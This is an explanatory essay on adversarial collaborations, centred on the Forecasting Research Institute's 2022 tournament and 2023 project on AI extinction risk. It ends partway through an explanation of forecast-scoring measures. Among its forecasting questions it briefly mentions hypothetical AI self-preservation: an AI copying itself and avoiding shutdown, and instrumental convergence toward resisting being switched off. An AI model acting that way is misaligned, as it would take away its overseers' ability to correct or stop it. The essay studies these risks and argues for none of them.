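# Adversarial collaborations on AI risk: agreeing in advance what would change skeptics' and concerned experts' minds

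## What an adversarial collaboration is and what makes an observation a crux

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would count for each side. Psychologists developed the method as an alternative to attacking each other in print, and neuroscientists have used it to test theories of consciousness. Since 2023, forecasters and AI researchers have also used it to study whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or something close to it. Some people who have studied that question put the chance this century at one in four or more, and others at one in a thousand or less. The question might not be settled until 2100, so both camps have a reason to look for earlier observations that should change their estimates.

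*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the fullest attempt, a 2023 project with 22 participants that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised. The method came from psychology, where it already had a mixed record.

### Kahneman's method

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who named the method, came to it through an argument with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalled that some forty years earlier they had run a series of experiments on visual perception and disagreed about what the results meant. They decided to settle the disagreement by experiment. Kahneman would design a study and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He would get the result he had predicted, and within minutes she would explain why it fitted her view. When she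 finally designed a test of his theory and it went against him, he did the same.

Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". In his explanation, people reason forward from their theory before an experiment. They can't see how it could produce an unwelcome result, so they provisionally concede that such a result would count against them. Once the result is in, they only have to work backward from it to a slightly amended theory, which is much easier. They can do this without acting in bad faith. A statement of what would change your mind is therefore a forecast of your own future reasoning, and you make it when you are worst at imagining how you could explain the result away.

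The formal procedure came later, partly from Kahneman's dislike of what he called "angry science", the round of critique, reply and rejoinder in which each side refutes the weakest argument in a caricature of the other's position. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol. The opponents design a first study together. Each tries to identify results that would change their mind at least somewhat, and explains beforehand how they would interpret results that went against them. A neutral arbiter writes this down, controls the data, and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other refuses to cooperate. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman acknowledged in an *Erratum* later in 2001 that Gary Latham, Miriam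 Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar. In their description of the method, Rosenberg and colleagues also require each side to show that it can state the other's view fairly.

The 2001 paper also contained a worked case. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people who read a description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was misleading people, and predicted that the error would vanish if they were asked how many of 100 such women are "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that it would persist.

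The first experiment supported Kahneman. One group guessed on average that 24.6 of the 100 women were bank tellers, while another group, which got Hertwig's wording, guessed 40.2. Hertwig removed an unrelated filler question in his follow-up study, and the error disappeared (21.4 against 21.8). Kahneman included several fillers in his, and the error came back (14.3 against 22.8). None of them had expected this pattern. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people avoid it under some conditions, but they still disagreed about why.

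People who argue about AI risk have no such laboratory. They can't run a second experiment when the first disappoints them. They have to write a question about the world and wait some years for the answer, so choosing the question well matters more.

### Predictions, bets and cruxes

A prediction is a probability that someone gives to an event. A bet needs two people whose predictions differ enough for both to like the odds. A good bet between a skeptic and a worried person often isn't a good test of their disagreement.

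The FRI project shows why a question the two sides would bet on may not be a crux. Its participants disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they called the ultimate question, or U. (They counted human extinction, or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.) They also forecast shorter-term questions, including whether government would require testing of AI models before release by 2030. The median worried participant gave this an 80% chance and the median skeptic 10%, so both would have expected to profit from a bet at even odds. Yet the median forecast of catastrophe was 21% in the worried group and 0.1% among the skeptics, whether or not the requirement came in. Going by those medians, neither group would have learned anything about the risk from the outcome of the bet.

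FRI used "crux" for a question that does better on this count. An indicator is a short-term question with a deadline and stated conditions for a yes or no answer, and it "resolves" when it gets one of those answers. A crux is an indicator whose answer would change someone's forecast of U. Two people can share a crux and give the same probability of a yes, which leaves them nothing to bet on, but they may still learn a lot from the answer.

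Whether a question is a crux also depends on probability. Rosenberg and colleagues reserve the term for questions that matter after weighting the size of the change of mind by how likely it is. Some discussions of AI risk use "crux" more broadly, for anything that would cause a large change of mind, however improbable. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would make people more concerned. For example, a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents would frighten almost anyone, but someone who gives it a one in five hundred chance shouldn't expect to learn much by waiting for it.

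### Conditional forecasts and the averaging rule

To find cruxes, the FRI team asked participants for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, they asked how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if a particular forecasting question resolved yes by 2030.

A forecaster can interpret a question about the risk of catastrophe given some event in two ways. Suppose the event is the US government passing a set of AI regulations. You might estimate what the regulations would do to the risk with everything else held fixed, and give a lower number. Or you might consider what sort of world passes such regulations, conclude that something alarming has probably happened there, and give a higher number. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants did the second. So a participant who forecasts a higher risk of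 catastrophe if the regulations pass doesn't necessarily think the regulations are harmful.

Conditional forecasts have to fit together with the forecast a person already holds. Write C for the event in the candidate crux. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after learning each of the two possible answers, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what this rule allows with two imaginary forecasters, Alice and Bob, and the question of whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030.

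| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Risk of extinction from AI if it happens | 90% | 90% |
| Risk if it does not happen | about 0.1% | about 0.7% |
| Risk now | 1% | 40% |

For Alice, 1% of 90% is 0.9%, and 99% of about 0.1% adds the remaining tenth of a point, for a total of 1%. For Bob, 44% of 90% is 39.6%, which is nearly all of his 40%. Their estimates of the danger of AI are 39 percentage points apart, but they agree almost completely about what the danger depends on. They disagree about whether the growth will happen, and once they find out in 2030, their estimates will be less than one point apart either way. That makes the growth question close to a perfect crux and an excellent subject for a bet.

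FRI used the rule to calculate the risk if the answer was no, so it asked participants only for the risk if the answer was yes. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of the event at 35% and the risk given the event at 28% must put the risk without it at about 15.7%. The rule also helps identify answers that can't all be true. If you think the overall risk is 1%, you can't also think that some event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 10%, because those two figures imply an overall risk of at least 2%.

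A coherent forecaster therefore can't expect to move in a known direction. If you are sure you will be more worried by 2030 whichever way the question resolves, you should be more worried now. Someone with a very low forecast also can't expect it to move much. At 0.1%, they can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A skeptic who names only improbable events as reasons for real alarm may therefore just be consistent, though this is bound to look stubborn to concerned experts.

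Most of the skeptics in the FRI project were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a large comparison of superforecasters with other participants in an online competition, in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. Such a record is a good reason to listen to someone's probability for an event in 2030, but it is much weaker evidence about their conditional forecast for 2100, which nobody will be able to score for decades. We can check sooner, once the indicator resolves, whether they move to the number they gave, and Kahneman's experience with Treisman suggests that they might not.

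### What the method has achieved in science

Kahneman came to think that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", but he didn't think this made the method useless. All three of his experimental collaborations had produced messy results in which both sides made wrong predictions. He decided this was healthy, because researchers left alone pick experiments they sense will come out well for them, while an adversary pushes for ones that might prove them wrong. The rest of the field can then see which theory is in trouble, even if its proponents can't see it themselves.

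The best evidence on what participants think of adversarial collaborations comes from a survey by Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 of those projects replied. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said beliefs hadn't changed, and 41% gave answers that the researchers coded as "complicated". Some of this last group objected to the question, while others described more modest progress, such as finding out when each side's intuition was right. Most respondents thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider another adversarial collaboration.

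I think the 34% is generous. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the collaborations that collapsed in acrimony are missing. The figures also rely on people's memories of their own open-mindedness, because nobody measured their beliefs before and after. No respondent thought the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their adversary hadn't moved far enough. Tetlock is also an author of the FRI report.

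Adversarial collaborations sometimes bring the two sides closer to agreement. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), brought together two camps who disagreed about when people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The group ran two experiments, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged once they saw the results. The question was narrow, and an experiment could answer it directly.

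An adversarial collaboration settles less when the adversaries agree on a measurement but not on what result would count. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, went through 44 ways of measuring rigid thinking and found only one that every adversary accepted, which was how far people revise a political belief when shown evidence. They deliberately set no threshold for a meaningful difference. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives revised their beliefs very slightly less than liberals did. The adversaries all agreed on the size of the effect. They also agreed that it could be read as support both by people who think conservatives are more rigid and by people who think the two sides are equally rigid.

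The consciousness researchers did set pass and fail criteria, which proponents of both theories helped to write. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the theories on 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Workspace theorists hold that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, above all through the prefrontal cortex. They expected a burst of activity there when an image appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis of recordings from inside the brain, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Integrated information theorists, who define consciousness by how strongly a network influences itself, expected sustained synchrony at the back of the brain, but the study didn't find that either.

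The results counted against both theories, but not necessarily against their central claims. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a proposal about where in the brain that core operates, which is easier to test. The experiment tested the proposals about location, and as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist can revise the location and keep the core. Kahneman had predicted that theorists in this programme of consciousness projects would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. The outcome was less clear-cut. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the consortium declined to give a verdict and workspace proponents published their own reading of the data. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) raises the worry that projects costing millions may eliminate no theories, since revising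 a theory after new evidence is normal science.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a sister project on three theories, attributes part of the problem to the search for common ground. Every theory has to yield some prediction about a test, and the compromises this requires can leave the test measuring something peripheral to all of them. Questions about AI seem to me to carry the same risk. A question that resolves cleanly by 2030 and that both camps accept as fair may have little to do with what either camp thinks the danger depends on.

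Their remedy is to run several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, instead of relying on a single test. The theorists register how confident they are in each prediction, so that a failed prediction counts more against a theory if its proponents were sure of it. One experiment tests whether a spot that has faded from awareness reappears sooner when people move their eyes towards it than when the image moves instead. Proponents of active inference, who think that a change in what we consciously see requires some active sampling of the world, confidently predict that it will. Proponents of the other two theories predict either the same thing or no difference, and with less confidence, so a null result would count heavily against active inference and very little against the others.

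## 2022 and 2023: from a tournament without agreement to a project for 22 people

FRI first tried to bring the two sides together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The tournament wasn't an adversarial collaboration, and nobody had to name in advance what would change their mind. Morris, who wrote up FRI's plans after the tournament, recalled that the team had expected argument and deliberation to make the forecasts converge.

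### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Karger explained in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024) that many people who wanted numbers on existential risk were quoting a table of the philosopher Toby Ord's own estimates from his book *The Precipice*. Writers also used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction, so the team spent about six months on definitions. They defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

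Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose predictions come true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out that this works badly for existential risk, where feedback is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. So the organisers also paid participants for explanations that persuaded others and for predicting other participants' forecasts, a technique called reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a question even when nobody can check the answer, because your own best estimate is often a good guide to what other careful forecasters will say. In an earlier randomised experiment, it had produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. But it also rewards people for staying close to what they think is the common view. Participants who were best at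 predicting the others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, which may mean that they had better judgment or only that they were better at guessing what others thought.

Over four stages, participants wrote their own forecasts and reasons and then revised them in teams. The organisers had said in their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would team superforecasters with experts. They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions. The table below shows the median forecasts for 2100, with AI experts' figures in the two AI rows.

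| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

(In the podcast Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction from AI, but those are the figures for all causes.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. On the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

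Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely about distant dates, when no result was likely to embarrass them. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of this bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from systems far beyond today's would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimate is stronger evidence, because it means the most worried participants misjudged the views of the people they were supposed to persuade.

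The two groups also agreed about much of what they could check soon. Their forecasts of how AI would do by 2030 on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading hardly differed. (FRI has since published results for the first batch of resolved tournament questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*) When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, their median forecast of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still only a third of the AI experts' forecast without that assumption, so different expectations about whether AGI would arrive could explain only part of the gap.

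### What the critics objected to

The blogger Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, eleven times the AI experts' median. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), he considered several easy ways to dismiss the tournament's results and rejected most of them. He didn't think that bad incentives explained the low numbers or that the forecasters were incompetent. On pandemics, for example, where there are centuries of data, both groups had given reasonable answers. He called the result "a real, strong disagreement". But he suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. He still lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%.

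Alexander relied heavily on Peter McCluskey, who had taken part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of the others. McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought that participants had spread their efforts to persuade each other too thinly across 59 questions. He would have dropped most of them and focused on two: when an AGI with unintended goals would become dangerous, and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

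McCluskey's main success was with a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and they began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this participant had similar doubts that they never described. If most of the skeptics had several such doubts, a discussion spread over dozens of questions was unlikely to address them all. McCluskey also admitted that he had been unprepared, because he had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think otherwise.

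His complaint about expertise may partly reflect the small fraction of participants he dealt with. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an expert sample that included well-published AI researchers from leading industrial and academic laboratories. But the experts who stayed to the end weren't typical of their fields. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

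Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the medium. He had often changed his views in conversation, but he wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and hold calls. Another participant, commenting on the same announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting, often more than a week, for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. This participant never felt connected to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

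### How the 2023 project worked

FRI's follow-up project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues say they designed it partly to find out whether criticisms like these were right. Laird had published a post-mortem in March, but Alexander's and McCluskey's posts appeared in July, after the project ended, so FRI can't have been replying to those two. Morris says the team wanted to make sure that the failure to converge wasn't a fluke of the tournament's method.

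The new project had 22 participants and focused mainly on AI risk. For the skeptical side, FRI picked eleven people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, given good reasons, and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, FRI wanted eleven people who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the people it chose also had good public records as short-run forecasters.

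Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side and recommended reading for the skeptics. The foundation also supplied an expert for a question-and-answer session. This largely answers the complaint that nobody competent had made the case for worry, because people who took that case seriously chose its advocates. It also makes the concerned group a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. FRI selected both groups for their disagreement, so the initial gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are.

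FRI first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, along with other material on existential risk from AI. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's research agency ARIA. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no matching reading list for the concerned group, and no sessions with prominent skeptics. The project was therefore a fairly thorough test of whether learning the other side's case would change the skeptics' minds, but a weaker test for the concerned group.

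Everyone gave an initial forecast on the ultimate question. Most of the discussion then took place on an online forum, where FRI's moderators opened threads on areas of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look together for cruxes, which FRI turned into forecasting questions as the project went on.

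FRI moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and left a few others unmoderated. With two people on each call and 22 participants, each person averaged a little over three hours of moderated conversation. Laird had wanted this kind of conversation, but most of the work was still reading and writing.

FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, while the median concerned participant put in 31. Some participants carried on unpaid. The skeptics' extra reading and sessions explain some of the difference, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. In Rodriguez and Harris's episode, Karger said that participants spent "maybe 50 to 100 hours" on the topic, which fits the skeptics much better than the concerned participants.

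### How far the forecasts moved

These are the two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start and end of the project.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

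The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, or a fifth, and nearly all of that came from the concerned side. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, but the change in the skeptics' median doesn't reflect a clear shift across the group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' mean fell even though their median rose.

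A change of 0.02 points is also very hard to interpret when the probabilities are this small. Morris notes that people's estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Replying to a comment about this, an FRI employee expected the format to affect superforecasters and experts less, but FRI hadn't tested this.

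Six of the eleven people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and regulators were starting to pay attention. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public opinion had made a slowdown in AI research seem more feasible. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected, and a third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. These three changes account for about three-quarters of the total decline in the group's forecasts.

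Of the remaining three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason. The point about extinct species is the only stated reason that sounds like a change of mind about the underlying argument, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't say whether a skeptic prompted it.

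FRI can't separate the effect of the project from the effect of the news, because it had no comparison group of similar people who forecast the same question in April and May without taking part. The participant who went from 21% to 18%, for example, hadn't really included regulation in the original estimate, and a forecasting project might well encourage "thinking a bit more deeply" about it. The news also affected people differently. Some became more worried after seeing the new systems, and Alexander reported that forecasts of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. Some people who were already very worried became a little less so after seeing the reaction to the new systems.

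### Whether the two sides understood each other

Perhaps skeptics and concerned experts still disagreed after two months because they had misunderstood each other's arguments. FRI looked for signs of this in the forum, on the calls, and in a final survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments each side had put forward. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers and compared the arguments each side listed for its own view with the ones its opponents listed for it.

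The skeptics gave these reasons for a low forecast:

- Many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100.
- Killing every human being is very hard.
- The arguments for danger are theoretical and lack real examples.
- There is little evidence that AI systems would want to harm people on a large scale.
- People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control.
- 2100 is too soon for AI that could cause extinction, even if such AI comes eventually.

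The concerned group's version of the skeptical case covered the number of steps required, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of evidence and the human ability to control dangerous technology. It did not separately list the claim that 2100 is too soon, although two participants came close when they mentioned doubts about very fast economic growth. This omission is significant because the two groups turned out to have very different timescales in mind.

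The concerned group's own case was that many things must go right for humanity to survive, that past frequencies are hard to use to predict something unprecedented, that recent progress has been fast, that alignment is difficult, and that there are commercial and political incentives to be careless. The group also cited instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The skeptics reproduced nearly all of this. One of them, whom FRI calls Blake, wrote in the other side's voice, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to explain why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern.

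The skeptics left out the opening claim. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed the omission and thought it described the disagreement better than the institute's own account did. The claim mirrors the skeptics' first argument, and the estimated risk depends heavily on which version you start from. If extinction requires ten independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival instead requires ten independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is only about 35%. A skeptic could recite everything else on the concerned group's list and still be doing what that group considers the wrong calculation. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant in support of this claim, so it may have been less central to the group than its place at the top of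 the list suggests.

A more general problem with the lists is that they describe groups. Each person named three arguments, so eleven people could together cover the other side's case even if none of them could give all of it. Morris had described a stricter requirement in FRI's plans. Each side would have to show that it fully grasped an argument before rebutting it, for example by passing an ideological Turing test, in which you state your opponents' view so well that a judge can't tell you from one of them. The 2023 survey had no such judges, and the researchers themselves decided that the summaries matched.

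FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong. People can be satisfied with courteous opponents who have missed their point, so these ratings are weak evidence either way.

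A misunderstanding of the question seems less likely. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe is so strict that a skeptic might have given a low number while expecting AI to kill billions. So FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The skeptics' figure is about eight times their forecast of existential catastrophe, so the definition affected their answers, but the two sides were still 31 percentage points apart.

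Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, though they allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. Karger went further in the podcast. He thought they could reject the explanation, though he added that readers might disagree. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 100 hadn't, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours. FRI can show that skeptics who had read the case for concern, questioned its advocates and learned to state most of it were about as unworried as before. At least for these eleven people, that rules out Alexander's suggestion that they hadn't had time to take the arguments in. The concerned participants spent 31 hours and had no reading list, so it is less clear that they gave the skeptical case the same attention.

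If the skeptics did understand the arguments, their refusal to change their minds is itself evidence, and people disagree about what it shows. One commenter on FRI's summary argued that when a long and complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, the argument probably isn't good enough. The commenter added that superforecasters had little to lose by raising their forecasts to 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety would have to give up the belief that their work may be among the most important in history. Alexander had drawn the opposite lesson from the tournament. He felt some pressure to defer to the superforecasters when he knew only their numbers, but much less after reading McCluskey's account of their reasons.

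## How the short-term indicators were chosen and scored

Skeptics who could state the case for concern but still weren't worried may have disagreed with the concerned experts about what would happen in the next few years. If so, disagreement over some question about the world in 2030 should explain much of the gap between the two groups. FRI's staff and the participants spent April and May 2023 looking for such questions, and FRI scored each one by how much its answer would change people's forecasts of catastrophe.

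### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas on the fortnightly calls and in forum threads on topics such as robotics and policy. FRI also considered suggestions from AI experts it was interviewing for another project. It had explained to participants how it would measure the quality of a crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that every two weeks, the staff picked about eleven promising ideas and quickly turned them into forecasting questions. This produced 33 questions, for which they requested "flash" forecasts, recommending ten minutes on each. FRI then wrote four more questions with fuller conditions and asked participants to spend about an hour on each and explain their reasoning. Three of these were new versions of flash questions. The fourth, about explosive economic growth, runs until 2070, while the rest resolve by the end of 2030.

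For each question, FRI asked for P(C) and P(U given C) and inferred P(U given not C) from the averaging rule. This saved time, but FRI never learned how high participants themselves would have put the risk if the question resolved "no".

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a later post that builds on FRI's method, suggests asking for that number too. In its example, an expert first puts the risk of some event at 10%. The expert then estimates the chance of a related event and the risk with and without it, which together imply an overall risk of 13%. The post treats the mismatch as useful information, because thinking about the related event has changed the expert's mind. FRI's procedure could detect a mismatch only if the numbers were impossible.

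The staff used their judgement to narrow 250 ideas to 33 questions. Nobody made forecasts on most of the ideas they passed over, so a better crux may have been among them. Some evidence suggests that a deliberate search for questions is worthwhile. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters, wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and had eight forecasters rate them. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about AI extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is a weak comparison, because people on those platforms mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake.

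The hurried wording also affected the results. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered a great deal to the risk. But the median participant in each group said their forecast wouldn't change if, by 2030, there were four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing it. One participant complained that everything depended on who was judging, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast". A question about something important may therefore score zero because it was badly worded.

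FRI left many judgement calls to panels, some more neutral than others. For example, each camp would recommend half of the panel for the in-depth question about US regulation, but the concerned group would choose the whole panel that decided whether anyone had solved the alignment problem.

### What an answer is worth to one person

FRI's main measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects an indicator's answer to improve their forecast of U. It is based on a common way of scoring forecasts, in which your score is the logarithm (base 10 here) of the probability you gave to what happened. If you gave an event a 20% chance, you score about −0.70 if it happens and −0.10 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

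Now suppose you learn something and change your forecast from q to p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the improvement in your score that you should expect from the change, assuming the new forecast is right:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero if you haven't changed your mind, and it grows as the new forecast gets further from the old one. VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely you think each answer is:

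VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C) ‖ P(U))

The forecaster in the first section puts the risk at 20% and the chance of a yes at 35%. A yes would raise the risk estimate to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. In Rosenberg and colleagues' version of this example, the question is whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030.

Suppose the answer is yes and the forecast rises from 20% to 28%. If a catastrophe follows, the new forecast scores 0.146 better than the old one. If there is no catastrophe, it scores 0.046 worse. Weighting the unrounded differences by 28% and 72% gives an expected improvement of 0.00797. If the answer is no and the forecast falls to 15.7%, the same calculation gives 0.00267. The VOI is then 35% of 0.00797 plus 65% of 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

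*The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the same calculation in code and identifies the result as the mutual information between the two questions, a standard measure of how much knowing the answer to one reduces uncertainty about the other. It also warns against questions that overlap with U. For example, "AI causes a catastrophe and something else happens" would score very well but be useless as an early indicator.

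A VOI of 0.0045 is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI compares it with the VOI of a perfect question, whose answer would tell you for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, a perfect question has a VOI of 0.217. The self-copying question therefore scores about 2.1% of the maximum.

The most a question can be worth depends heavily on a participant's starting probability. The maximum is about 0.24 for the median concerned participant, who starts at 25%. It is about seventy times smaller, 0.0034, for the median skeptic, who starts at 0.1% and so already feels almost sure of the answer.

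FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%. Raw VOI still scores the second change nearly nine times as high as the first, with a KL divergence of about 0.0015 compared with 0.00017. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, giving about 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. Percent of maximum is therefore the better figure for comparing skeptics with concerned participants. McCaslin and colleagues also came to prefer it, because they found raw VOI hard to interpret.

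Most people would call a question important even if it scored only about 5% of the maximum. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, such a question could have a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower their estimate to about 6%, while a no would raise it to about 30%. In McCaslin and colleagues' comparison, the best question averaged 6.34% of the maximum and the best of the popular platform questions averaged 0.28%.

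In the 2023 project, at least half of the concerned group had a question worth 5.29% of the maximum or more to them, and at least half of the skeptics had one worth 9.53% or more. These figures are probably too high because they use each person's highest score on more than thirty questions, most of which they had answered in ten minutes. If a careless answer made a question look very informative, this method would tend to select it.

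### Whether an answer brings two people closer

A question can be very informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. FRI's second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is how much an answer should shrink or widen the disagreement between them. FRI first measures the disagreement by adding the KL divergence from one forecast to the other and the divergence in the opposite direction:

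D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

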